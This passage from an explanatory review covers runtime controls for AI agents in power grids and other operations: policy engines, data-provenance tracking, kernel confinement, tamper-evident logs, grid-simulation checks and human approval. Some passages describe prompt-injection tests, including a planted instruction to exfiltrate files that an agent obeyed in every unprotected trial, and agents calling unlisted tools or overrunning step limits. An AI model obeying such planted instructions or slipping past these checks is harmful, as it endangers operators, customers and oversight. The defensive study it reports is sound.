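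The two groups of players were comparable but not identical, because people chose their own tier and the hardest one attracted more persistent players. This difference can't explain a fall from 74.6 per cent to zero, and if anything it makes the zero more convincing. The larger concern is that one company built the system, ran the contest and published the results. Uchibeke discloses this and says APort will release anonymized data.

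The contest also provides no false rejection rate, because Uchibeke reports no figures for legitimate transfers. The engine refused 173 calls with missing or malformed fields. These errors were probably deliberate, given that it was a contest, but the engine would also refuse a legitimate call from an agent that omitted the currency by mistake.

In a separate test of 1,000 requests, the median decision took 53 milliseconds, and 99 per cent took less than 77. These figures cover processing on APort's servers, not network travel time. Checking the request against the rules took only about 15 of the 53 milliseconds, and the rest was spent finding the passport, signing the decision and handling the web request. Running the check on the operator's own machine took 174 milliseconds, because the software started a new Python process each time.

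Other designs are much faster. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports, from a single benchmark, that all its checks for one tool call take about 0.17 milliseconds on a laptop. Even a 53-millisecond delay hardly matters when the model takes seconds to choose an action. It would matter for a protective relay, but nobody should use a language model for that job anyway.

### Breaches made of permitted steps

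The water company's agent could stay within its $5,000 limit on each call and still pay out far too much by splitting one large correction into six refunds of $4,900, for a total of $29,400. Uchibeke's sample passport includes a daily cap of $25,000, but the published algorithm keeps no running total, so another component would have to supply one. Uchibeke acknowledges the weakness, and a draft of the next version adds rule sets that track totals over a rolling period. The SEC made brokers count their open orders for much the same reason.

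A running total helps only when the steps can be measured in the same unit. Reading confidential data and later sending an external email have no common unit, and each call passes when checked on its own.

Rules that depend on earlier steps are a minority, but most organizations probably have some. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, studied the written instructions for AI agents in 64 popular software projects. Of the 1,361 rules they counted, 16 per cent depended on the order of events, such as running the tests before saving a change to the shared code, or on where data had come from. Such rules appeared in 81 per cent of the projects.

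In symbols, the policy function of Kaptein and colleagues is

π(A, P, s*, Σ)

where A is the agent, P its path so far, s* the proposed action, and Σ the state of the organization, kept as a record shared by all its agents. An ordinary permission is the special case that ignores P and Σ and returns only 0 or 1.

Σ is necessary because two agents can cause a breach together even when each behaves properly. For example, a power company might have to keep its outage plans away from the agents that trade electricity. If a planning agent reads the plans and then asks a trading agent for help, neither agent's own path may contain a breach, but a shared record of who has read what would reveal it.

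Several policies can apply to the same action, and Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores into the probability that the action breaks at least one:

v = 1 − ∏(1 − π)

The symbol ∏ means to multiply together the values of (1 − π) for all the policies. For example, one of the paper's sample policies scores an external message by the most sensitive data the agent has read, so data at level 1 on a scale of 5 gives 0.2. Another gives a score that rises steadily with the number of steps, so an agent that has used 50 of its 100 permitted steps gets 0.5. The combined score is 1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6.

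The 0.6 in the example is better understood as a measure of concern than as a probability, because an agent halfway through its steps does not have a 50 per cent chance of breaking a rule. The formula also treats the policies as independent. If 0.2 and 0.5 were true probabilities, the combined figure could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, depending on how far the two risks overlap. A long list of policies makes the problem worse. Fifty policies that each give a harmless action 0.02 would together give it 0.64, and an operator that blocked everything above 0.5 would stop it.

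Kaptein and colleagues expect most real policies to be simple yes-or-no rules, which avoid these problems because v is 1 if the action breaks any rule and 0 otherwise. They also expect the engine to store a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity level so far, instead of rereading thousands of steps. This is plausible, but the paper is conceptual and contains no experiment. It lists calibrating the scores as an open problem.

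### Tracking what influenced an action

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) is the best source of experimental results on rules about earlier steps. Its system, FORGE, records an agent's messages, tool calls and results as a graph that links each event to the events that may have influenced it. Engineers write the rules in Datalog, a language that derives new facts from known ones. One rule blocks an external email that depends, directly or through any chain of earlier events, on both an untrusted document and sensitive data.

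This is more precise than banning all external email after a restricted read, the crude rule that Schneider's theory leads operators towards. But FORGE has to treat whatever a model writes as dependent on everything earlier in its conversation. In a long conversation with a single agent, the more precise rule becomes much like the blanket ban.

Five of the seven authors also wrote the paper on a similar system, PCAS (Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems). According to Uchibeke, PCAS raised compliance from 48 to 93 per cent across several leading models, with no violations in the runs it monitored. The 93 per cent compliance and the absence of violations seem to conflict, unless the compliance figure also depends on whether the agent completed its task.

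In one test of FORGE, a document contained a planted instruction to send secret files to an outsider. An agent with only a warning in its prompt obeyed in all five trials, while with FORGE no files got out in any trial. That is a tiny sample with a small, older model. In a system of agents that look for drug side effects, FORGE cut unauthorized accesses to US Food and Drug Administration data from 40 over 15 trials to none. On AgentDojo, a standard test of planted instructions, it cut the share of successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent.

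When Palumbo and colleagues added FORGE to agents on AgentDojo, the share of tasks completed without any attack fell from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent. A stricter method of tracking data reduced it to 33.2 per cent. Agents did better with FORGE on customer-service tests, where success on airline tasks rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent. FORGE tells the agent why it has blocked an action, which probably helped some agents correct their mistakes.

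FORGE's median decision time in the customer-service tests was less than a millisecond. But in the planted-instruction test, the whole task took 35 to 104 per cent longer, partly because a refused agent calls the model again and tries something else. Decision time alone can therefore badly understate how much a check slows an agent.

Palumbo and colleagues offer a formal guarantee that an action the policy denies never runs. The guarantee holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and records every relevant event correctly, and it covers only the policy as written. FORGE can use a language model to translate plain-language rules into Datalog, but nothing guarantees that the translation is complete.

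*NOMOS* (2026) describes a similar tool that compiles written company policies into checks on tool calls. The checks reduced breaches per action 26-fold in an airline test and 4.5-fold in a retail test. Nearly all the remaining breaches involved clauses that the compiled rules had left out. In the retail test, two missing clauses, on where refunds go and on exchanges for the same item, accounted for 21 of the 40 breaches that remained. Policy-as-Prompt missed rules too, but its classifier also made errors on the rules it had. With compiled checks, an engineer can at least list the missing clauses and add them.

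### Programs that the agent starts

A program that the agent starts can open files, make connections and start other programs without another tool call, so a check at the tool call does not cover those actions. An agent with no bad intent might run a routine clean-up script without noticing that it also deletes data the operator has to keep.

The operating system still handles each of these operations. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey published in November 2026, therefore treats confining running programs as a separate kind of control.

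ActPlane, a system from Zheng and colleagues, puts the rules in the kernel, the core of the operating system. When a process reads a protected file, the kernel attaches a label to the process, and the label spreads to whatever the process writes or starts. A rule can stop any process with that label from connecting to an outside server. ActPlane also lets an agent write rules for itself, because the agent often has details that its operator left vague, such as which command runs the tests. The agent can add restrictions, but it can't weaken those that the operator loaded before it started. The SEC gave brokers' customers a similar freedom to add restrictions of their own.

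Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 190 traces, or sequences of realistic coding work, that an AI agent generated from 38 rules. The agent broke a rule in 114 traces and complied in the other 76. Some breaches happened in the tool call itself, and others in a program that the call had started.

| Method | Correct outcomes | Breaches corrected, of 114 | Compliant traces wrongly stopped, of 76 |
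|---|---|---|---|
| A language model judging each call | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Fixed patterns applied to each call | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| Data tracking at the tool call | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

The methods performed about equally well on direct breaches. ActPlane did better mainly on breaches inside other programs, where the three methods that operate at the tool call missed nearly all the breaches in the hardest group.

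The middle column counts a breach as corrected only if the agent then complied. ActPlane without explanations does worst on this measure, yet it detected 75.4 per cent of the breaches, almost as many as the full version's 77.2 per cent. Most agents that got a refusal without an explanation failed to recover from it. Detection matters more to an operator that mainly wants to prevent harm, and the other three methods detected only 34 to 40 per cent of breaches.

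Even the full version missed more than a fifth of the breaches and wrongly stopped almost a quarter of the compliant traces. The kernel applies its rules exactly, but a language model had translated them from plain English and made some too narrow or too broad. When Zheng and colleagues let the model revise each rule that had failed, ActPlane handled 26 of the 28 missed or uncorrected breaches. The model had studied those same failures first, so new breaches would probably be harder to handle.

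In a second test, on 361 workplace tasks that invite unsafe behaviour, agents without ActPlane did something unsafe in 106. ActPlane stopped 78 of these. It also intervened in 16 per cent of the tasks that had been safe without it. It added 1.9 per cent to running time for typical agent work and up to 8.4 per cent for a demanding job with 100 active rules.

Some of the misses in the second test involved harmful messages or file contents, and others involved changes inside a separate service, such as a database. A new setpoint for generator 4 would be a change of the latter kind, because it takes effect on another machine and the kernel on the agent's computer handles only a network connection to that machine. A tool-call check can compare the setpoint with a limit but may miss what a script does, so an operator whose agents can run code needs both tool-call and kernel-level checks.

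*AgentBouncer* (2026) describes one way to connect the two levels. The component that checks system operations also receives the name of the running tool and the text the model wrote just before calling it. But a language model makes some of the decisions, so those are less predictable than a fixed rule's.

### Records that a later audit can use

An enforcement point can log every request it receives, but an audit also depends on what each entry contains. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) list what an auditor needs from such a log: what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is intact. Most logs omit some of this. For example, a log of only completed actions does not show that an agent was refused twice before it found a version of the request that passed.

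A single missing field can make a rule impossible to audit. To check whether an agent broke generator 4's ramp limit, an auditor needs the time of each command and the output before and after it. If the log contains only target values, nobody can tell whether a drop from 180 to 150 megawatts took one minute or eleven. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable, and logging more actions does not help if every entry lacks the same field. Before the agent goes live, an operator can avoid this by listing the fields each rule needs.

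The log should also identify the agent's version. Kaptein and colleagues propose storing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the agent's definition, and comparing it with a newly computed one at the start of each task. This would reveal a changed prompt or a new tool, but probably not the vendor's unannounced update in the power-grid example, because the operator's definition would still name the same model.

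Hashes can also protect the log. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks every later link. Nian and colleagues rank hash chains above logs that only forbid deletions. They rank digital signatures highest because outsiders can then verify the entries without trusting the system that wrote them. In the Medicare case, signatures could have helped investigators confirm that OpenAI's logs were unaltered, but not that OpenAI had interpreted them correctly.

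Even a signed chain can miss some tampering. In a test of its own log, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* found that the chain exposed altered entries but not the deletion of the most recent ones, because nothing recorded how long the log should be. *aiAuthZ* (2026) adds that an administrator with enough access could rewrite the whole chain. The remedy is to copy the latest hash regularly to a place the administrator can't change. The same design lets an operator erase personal details from old entries while keeping proof of each decision, which would be useful to a hospital.

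Keeping good records need not slow an agent much. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a system that checks each tool call and writes signed, chained records, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99 per cent of them. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 harmless actions a day would have about 1,200 of them held up.

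Aegis is weakest at recording who is responsible for a call. Its log identifies the agent that made the call and the session it belonged to, but not the full chain of requests behind it. Version 1.0 of the Open Agent Passport also doesn't define how one agent delegates to another. If a planning agent asks a switching agent to open a breaker, the operator has to make sure the original requester's identity is passed along with the request. Otherwise, an auditor investigating a bad command may be able to trace it only to the last agent in the chain.

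## Simulating a grid command and asking staff to approve it

A command to open a breaker can come from a known requester, stay within the agent's permissions and leave a complete record, and still overload another line. When one line goes out of service, its power shifts to the others at once, so whether the command is safe depends on the state of the whole network at that moment. Checking the command against a list of permissions does not account for that state.

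People with full authority have made this mistake too. On the evening of 4 November 2006, E.ON Netz, which ran part of Germany's transmission grid, switched off a high-voltage line at a shipyard's request. It had planned this with neighbouring grid companies for the early hours of the next day, but moved it forward. According to the *Interim Report* (2006) by UCTE, the association of continental Europe's grid operators, E.ON told its neighbours about the change very late and did not properly check the switching for the new time.

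Eight minutes before the switching, E.ON's staff judged from experience that it would be safe, according to a timeline from EPRG (2024), an energy research group at Cambridge. They did not run an N-1 analysis, the standard test of whether the grid would survive the failure of any one line, transformer or power plant. Later analysis showed that the grid would have failed this test. The neighbouring company RWE ran the test only for its own area, where the loading was high but secure. About half an hour after the switching, lines began to trip one after another. The grid split into three islands, and the disturbance affected more than 15 million households, according to Modern Power Systems.

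### Predicting the result before releasing the command

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, describes a check that predicts what a command would do to the grid and releases it only if the predicted state is within every limit. The agent has no credentials for the control system. It can only propose a typed command, which has a fixed name and fixed fields, and the prototype accepts four of them:

| Command | Fields | Main checks |
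|---|---|---|
| Change a generator's output | Generator, megawatts | Generator and line limits |
| Open a branch (a line or transformer) | Branch number | Network stays connected; line limits |
| Shed load (cut off some customers) | Location, fraction | Limits on total and critical load cut |
| Do nothing | None | Present state is within limits |

The software first checks that the command names real equipment and that its numbers are in range. It then applies the command to a read-only copy of the grid's current state, called a network twin, and calculates how the power would flow. If the result breaks a limit, the software blocks the command, lists the limits it would have broken, and passes the case to a person or to a separately certified controller.

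The calculation is a DC power flow, which despite its name is a simplified model of an alternating-current grid. The flow on each line is

f = b × (θ₁ − θ₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the voltage angles at the two ends and b, the susceptance, measures how readily the line carries power. These equations are linear, so a computer solves them very quickly. The price is that the model ignores voltage levels and reactive power, the part of the current that does no useful work but keeps voltages up.

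Rafy writes the release rule as a function G of the current state x and the proposed action a:

G(x, a) = 1 if a is well formed and f̂(x, a) is in S; otherwise G(x, a) = 0

Here f̂(x, a) is the state the model predicts, and S is the set of safe states. A state is in S only if the network is connected, the flow equations have a solution, every branch is within its rating, every generator is within its limits, and the load cut off is within its limits. The software releases the command only when G is 1.

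Rafy proves that no released command can take the grid outside S, under three assumptions:

1. Every request to the equipment passes through G.
2. The equipment carries out only released commands.
3. The model exactly predicts every quantity that S uses.

The proof takes only a few lines because the assumptions nearly imply the conclusion. An operator can come close to meeting the first two by carefully controlling credentials and network routes, as with Anderson's reference monitor, but no model of a real grid meets the third.

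The check has an advantage over a text filter because it ignores the reason for the command. Rafy gives the example of a tampered work order that tells an agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. However well an attacker disguises the instruction, the check still blocks the command because the line is heavily loaded. But the model contains only the grid, so a version that could also close lines would probably release the command to switch line 7 back on while the crew was working on it, since restoring a line usually reduces the load on the others.

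### Two lines and a wrong rating

Suppose two parallel lines are the only connection between two substations, and carry 60 and 40 megawatts. Their susceptances must then be in the ratio 3 to 2, because both have the same angle difference. An agent proposes opening the second line for maintenance. If supply and demand stay the same, the first line has to carry all 100 megawatts. What happens next depends on its rating, the most it can safely carry:

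| Rating in the model | True rating | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 MW | 80 MW | Block | Both lines stay in service |
| 110 MW | 110 MW | Release | The first line is within its limit |
| 110 MW | 88 MW | Release | The first line is overloaded by 12 MW |

The power-flow calculation is correct in all three cases, but in the last one the check compares the prediction with a wrong limit and approves an overload of about 14 per cent.

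Such errors are ordinary. An overhead line can carry less on a hot, still day, and a database may not reflect a replaced component. In 2006, E.ON's staff did not know that the protective devices at the two ends of a heavily loaded line between E.ON and RWE had different settings. A network twin built from E.ON's data alone could have contained the same error.

An operator can allow for errors by adding a safety margin m, so that the check releases a command only if

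|f| ≤ (1 − m) × rating

With a margin of 20 per cent, the check treats a rating of 110 megawatts as 88 and blocks the command. It also blocks the command when 110 is the true rating, which is a false rejection. When two sources give different limits for the same equipment, PJM (2020) uses the more conservative limit until somebody resolves the difference. This safeguard causes fewer false rejections, but it helps only if the operator receives both figures.

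### What the simulated attacks tested

Rafy tested TwinGridShield on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard teaching network with 14 connection points (buses), five generators and 20 branches. The network has no branch ratings suitable for the test, so he set each one at 25 megawatts or 135 per cent of the branch's normal flow, whichever was larger.

A random program, not a language model, proposed the commands. In 500 trials that represented an attack, Rafy set the program to choose an unsafe command 84 per cent of the time, and it did so in 421. Because Rafy chose this rate, it does not measure how often a planted instruction would mislead a real agent.

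The 421 unsafe commands are still useful for comparing checks. A check that tested only the format released all of them because they were all well formed. A text filter that looked for four known signs of an attack released 210. TwinGridShield released none and blocked no safe command.

The zero is less impressive than it looks, as Rafy acknowledges, because the same model, with the same ratings and limits, decided both which commands counted as unsafe and which ones to block. The result confirms that the software applies its rule correctly, but it can't show that the rule protects a grid that differs from the model.

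A second experiment introduced such differences. The check kept its original data, while Rafy judged the outcome using either different loads or lower ratings. These are the percentages of unsafe commands that the check accepted:

| Size of the error | Loads differ from the measurements | True ratings are lower than modelled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 1.94 | 10.24 |
| 10% | 4.02 | 16.85 |
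| 20% | 5.63 | 30.09 |

Load errors did less damage because they were random, up to the stated size in either direction, and partly cancelled out, whereas the rating errors all went the same way. It would be unusual for a database to overstate every rating by 20 per cent, though a heatwave can lower the true ratings of many lines at once.

A 20 per cent safety margin would have eliminated the 30.09 per cent, because it lowers the modelled ratings to the true ones. Rafy did not measure how many safe commands such a margin would block when the ratings are right, which an operator would need to know to choose a margin.

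### From 14 buses to a real grid

The check took a median of 0.18 milliseconds, and 95 per cent of checks took no more than 0.44. Checking a command on a real grid would take much longer. The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory once calculated 1 million cases for the grid of western North America in half a minute, using 10,240 processor cores. That is about 0.3 seconds of one core's time per case, or 1,700 times TwinGridShield's median. The comparison is rough, because the computers and probably the models were different, but it suggests that the 0.44 milliseconds is a poor guide to how long checks would take on a large network.

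TwinGridShield also calculates only the grid's state immediately after each command. It does not test whether the grid could then survive another failure. In 2006 the grid kept running for half an hour after E.ON opened the line, so a check of the immediate state might well have released that command. An N-1 analysis with correct data would have blocked it.

Adding an N-1 check requires one more calculation for every component that could fail. On the 14-bus network with one branch open, that would add 24 cases and perhaps 4 milliseconds. On a large grid with 5,000 possible failures at 0.3 seconds each, it would take 1,500 seconds of computing, or 15 seconds if the operator spreads the work over 100 cores. A planned switching operation can easily wait that long.

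More computing does not reveal effects that the model leaves out. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, found that the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 had many interacting causes, including oscillations and gaps in voltage and reactive power control. A DC model does not represent oscillations, voltage changes or reactive power, so a command that made these problems worse could still satisfy every line limit. A full AC power flow would show voltages outside their normal range, but detecting oscillations requires simulating how the grid changes from moment to moment.

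Sequences of commands are a smaller problem here than they were for the water company's refunds. Once a line is open, the grid measurements show it, so the next check takes it into account. However, a check can miss changes made since the last measurement. The Star's *Technology key to better anticipating and preventing outages* (2003) reported that PJM collected its grid measurements every two to ten seconds. If two agents each propose opening a different line within those seconds, both commands may pass against the same old snapshot, although together they would overload a third line. The remedy is to count pending commands as well as completed ones, as the SEC required brokers to do with orders.

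### A control-room assistant that waits for approval

A simulation can't resolve every question, so an operator may also want a person to approve each command. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built an assistant that works this way, using a 35-bus, 46-line model of the Greek transmission network.

Control-room staff ask the assistant questions in plain language, and a language model chooses from nine tools. Two find and retrieve measurements, two read notifications, one describes the network, two run simulations and two start forecasts. A separate layer of ordinary software enforces four rules:

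- Only the nine listed tools can run.
- One request can use no more than five steps, unless the operator changes the setting.
- No tool with side effects runs until staff approve it.
- Every number in the results comes from the tools. The model writes only a reference such as "F1", and the software fills in the value with its unit and time.

The three tools that count as having side effects are the line outage simulation and the two forecasts. None of them operates equipment, so the assistant tests an approval mechanism on actions that could do little harm. For tools that do send control commands or submit market bids, Rojas and colleagues recommend simulation, rule checks or human approval.

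When the model proposes one of the three, the software suspends the call and issues a token, a one-time code that expires after 300 seconds by default. The token is tied to the user, the session, the tool and the exact parameters, so an agent can't obtain approval to simulate the loss of one line and use it for another. Staff approve by pressing a button, and typing "approved" in the conversation has no effect.

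Mylonas and colleagues ran 118 tasks five times each, for 590 runs. Some tasks included planted instructions, false claims of authority or attempts to reuse a token. The assistant succeeded in 93.7 per cent of the runs, and chose the right tool and parameters in 96.5 per cent of the runs where this was measured. All four rules held in every run. They also held in 1,416 runs across four language models, which differed noticeably in how many tasks they completed.

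With the layer removed, the same model carried out all 45 runs that should have required approval. This is unsurprising, because only the layer could have stopped them. A more informative result came from the main test, where the model proposed tools outside the list 15 times and the layer blocked each attempt. When Mylonas and colleagues switched off only the step limit, 33 of 78 runs exceeded five steps, and one made 14 calls.

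If the runs were independent, 1,416 without a breach would support, with 95 per cent confidence, a compliance rate of at least

0.05^(1/1416) ≈ 99.8 per cent

This would still allow two breaches in every thousand runs, and many of the runs repeated similar tasks. The better reason to trust the rules is that engineers can read the code that enforces them, as they can with the Open Agent Passport.

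These tests did not measure human judgement, because the test program gave all the approvals. In three of 60 ordinary approval runs, the model proposed simulating the loss of one line when the task specified two. The approval rule still held, but a staff member would have had to notice the missing line. In five other runs, the model retrieved the wrong data, such as a solar forecast instead of a wind forecast. The answers labelled the data correctly, so an attentive reader could have spotted the mistake. Mylonas and colleagues plan a control-room study to find out whether staff notice such mistakes.

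### How carefully people approve

The best figures on human approval come from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless.

In a controlled experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to use Claude Code in a test environment and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

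Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most requests with a classifier, so it had an interest in human review doing badly. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Trained staff responsible for a real grid would presumably refuse more of the dangerous commands, but they probably would not be immune to the decline over 50 requests. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

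Adding a person to an automatic check may help less than an operator expects. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and missed 116. The testers refused only six of those 116, so 110 would still have got through if every command had needed approval from both.

People sometimes approve bad commands because the approval request gives them too little information. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), human review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

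"Open branch 12" is just as uninformative, but a simulation can help the approver as well as check the command. The request could state that the load on the first line will rise from 60 to 100 megawatts against a rating of 110. Someone who knows the line has been running hot all week may then question that rating, which the simulation can't do.

It may also help to ask staff about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of single commands. Many of those rejections probably reflect preferences about the work rather than concerns about danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. A control room could have staff approve a complete switching plan and use the simulation to check each step.

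One person can properly review only so many actions. If generator 4's agent takes 200 actions a day and each review takes two minutes, one person spends 6 hours and 40 minutes a day on that generator alone. If fixed rules and simulation handle the routine actions and only ten a day need a person, the reviews take 20 minutes. In a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) found that more dangerous actions got through when a reviewer was sent every action than when the reviewer was sent about two thirds of them, although this follows largely from his assumption that reviewers tire.

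An operator can check whether its reviewers are still paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends planting some wrong proposals that are blocked from taking effect even if a reviewer approves them. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), warning signs include reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and complex proposals taking no longer to review than simple ones. Rotating staff between tasks may help them stay attentive.

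Approval rates also measure only part of what experienced users do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often, but also interrupted their agents more often. Interrupting works for a coding task that runs for an hour, but it is much less useful for a breaker, which opens in a fraction of a second.

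### How long the grid can wait

The delay before a command takes effect has three main parts:

T = T(model) + T(check) + T(staff)

In the Greek assistant, a request took about 2.1 seconds on average, including 1.9 seconds for the language model and 12 milliseconds for the rule checks. With eight people using the system at once, the median request took 6.9 seconds, but the checks took only 16 milliseconds. Like the Open Agent Passport's 53 milliseconds, these checks add little delay compared with the model. If a person needs two minutes to approve a command, the total delay becomes about 60 times longer.

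Whether that matters depends on the process:

| Process | Time available | Could a language model choose the action? | Could staff approve each action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a faulty line | Hundredths of a second | No | No |
| Stopping a cascade of failures | Seconds to a minute or two | Rarely | No |
| Regular dispatch of generators | Five minutes | Yes | Only a few |
| Making the grid secure again after a failure | Up to 30 minutes | Yes | Yes |
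| Planning maintenance | Days to months | Yes | Yes |

Protective relays have to act before a fault damages equipment, so they use local measurements and fixed logic. Staff also have very little time to act once a cascade begins. In *Hintergründe zum Stromausfall vom 4.11.06*, Neumaier (2006) marks nine moments in the 2006 cascade, all within 18 seconds. The cascade in Spain and Portugal took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation. A human approval step can stop a command that would start a cascade, but conventional automation has to contain a cascade that has already started.

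Dispatch, which sets how much each generator produces, is a borderline case. PJM does it every five minutes, according to RTO Insider. A language model and a simulation can easily run in that time, but staff could approve only a handful of individual changes. They could instead approve limits in advance and review the proposals that fall outside them.

Approval fits best where staff already have time to study the grid. NERC's standards require operators to assess the grid's reliability every 30 minutes, according to a different report from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. PJM aims to bring the grid back within its most critical limits no more than 30 minutes after a failure. An agent could use the first few minutes to propose and simulate several remedies, leaving staff 20 minutes to choose one.

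The grid changes while a request awaits approval, so the simulation can be out of date by the time staff approve the command. The Greek assistant's 300-second token lasts as long as one of PJM's dispatch intervals. This is harmless when the token only starts a simulation, but if it opened a line, staff could approve a command based on flows from before the latest dispatch. The operator should therefore rerun the simulation after approval, immediately before releasing the command, and return the command to staff if the result has changed materially.

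The same applies to a command that somebody reschedules, as E.ON did in 2006. If an agent moves an approved command to another time, the software should cancel the approval and require a new simulation for the new time.

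## When the check and the agent rely on the same false data

Rerunning a simulation just before releasing a command solves the problem of old data, but doesn't help if the new data are wrong. Rafy states that TwinGridShield's guarantee does not cover incorrect measurements or an outdated record of how the lines connect. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested what happens when an agent and its check use the same wrong data, and how an operator could prevent it. The paper is a single-author preprint, and every test ran on one simulated local grid, so its comparisons between designs are more useful than its exact percentages.

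### Why agreement proves little

Suppose an agent reads the voltage on a street's power line, concludes that there is room for more solar power, and proposes to allow it. A separate check reads the same voltage, repeats the calculation and approves. If the reading is wrong, both conclusions are wrong, and the approval adds no evidence that the action is safe. Xia calls this a shared-evidence failure, and it can happen even when the check's software has no fault. Mylonas and colleagues similarly note of their Greek control-room assistant that a deterministic calculation gives the same output for the same input but does not make the input certain.

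Software engineers met a related problem in the 1980s. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work. They ran all the programs on a million test cases, and 23 of the programs were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But several programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated, and on some cases eight failed together. People tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem even when they work separately.

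Language models have this weakness too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 comparison of many models' answers, reports that nearly all pairs of models, when both are wrong, choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. The overlap is greater between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. In tests on medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves.

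An operator can reduce these overlaps by using a different model or a fixed rule as the check. Neither helps if the check reads the same wrong data as the agent, and many checks read the agent's data by design. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) built fixed rules to check an airline's customer-service agent. The rules read only the database the agent can read. They work well when the agent misapplies a policy to correct data, but if the database wrongly lists a ticket as refundable, the agent and the rule will both approve the refund.

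### Solar exports and the voltage limit

Xia studied a local grid where many small solar plants raise the nearby voltage when they export power. The study sets the upper voltage limit at 1.05, where 1.00 is the normal voltage. The agent must decide how much power a group of these plants may export without pushing any part of the network above that limit.

Local grids have few direct measurements, so software called a state estimator combines the available readings with a model of the network to calculate the most likely voltage everywhere. It also looks for readings that don't fit the others. This catches many faults, but an intruder who controls the data from the solar units may be able to supply false readings that fit together.

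None of these sources describes exactly this attack on an operator, but the equipment that carries such data is exposed. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), attackers got into the internal networks of grid connection points for more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms in December 2025. They damaged the controllers that report to the distribution company, which lost contact with the farms. The company lost readings rather than receiving false ones, which would have been much harder to notice. Falsifying the readings convincingly would have required more skill but some of the same access.

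Records can be wrong without an attacker. *Large-Scale Processing and Validation of Grid Data* (2025) reports that simple checks found errors, such as missing cable lengths, in 62 per cent of the networks in one grid company's database. Many were probably harmless. Recording the wrong phase is more dangerous. Most local grids carry power on three separate circuits, called phases. A house usually connects to one of them, and the company has to record which. Lee, Rehm and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Novel Power-Band based Data Segmentation Method* that entering this information by hand is error-prone and sending people to check it is costly.

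### Two voltages for the same street

In an example with invented numbers, an agent proposes letting a group of solar units export more power. The network model predicts that this will raise the voltage on one street by 0.009. The state estimator, using false data, calculates the present voltage as 1.030. A customer's smart meter, which reports through a different channel, measures it as 1.045.

| | Using the false estimate | Using the independent reading |
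|---|---|---|
| Voltage now | 1.030 | 1.045 |
| Predicted rise | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Voltage afterwards | 1.039 | 1.054 |
| Decision | Approve | Reject |

The independent check releases the export only if

m + r ≤ 1.05

at every meter it consults, where m is the meter reading and r is the predicted rise at that point. The estimated voltage no longer appears in the calculation, so the estimate can't override the meter.

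A simpler test would compare the meter with the estimate and raise an alarm if they differ too much. That would catch a gap of 0.015 but could miss a smaller one. If the estimate is 1.040 and the meter reads 1.043, the difference is no larger than ordinary meter error. Yet the voltage after the export would be 1.049 if calculated from the estimate, which is within the limit, and 1.052 if calculated from the meter, which is above it. In Xia's simulation, both tests used the same four readings, but comparing the two voltages let through 58 per cent of unsafe requests, while recalculating the result from the meters let through 3.2 per cent.

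The check reads the meters where the model predicts the largest voltage rise, rather than those with the highest estimated voltage, because an intruder who can falsify the estimate can make the real problem area look normal. When Xia ranked meters by estimated voltage instead, the check approved 15 per cent of unsafe requests, up from 3.2 per cent.

### Trying a small part of the action first

The predicted voltage rise can also be wrong, for example because the model places a solar unit on the wrong phase. The check therefore releases a fraction of the requested export, such as half, and measures how the voltage responds.

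Suppose the meter reads 1.038 and the predicted rise is again 0.009. The expected result is 1.047, so the request passes the meter test. In a trial, half the export should raise the voltage by 0.0045, but the meter shows a rise of 0.007, to 1.045. The full export would then raise it by about 0.014, to 1.052, so the check refuses the request.

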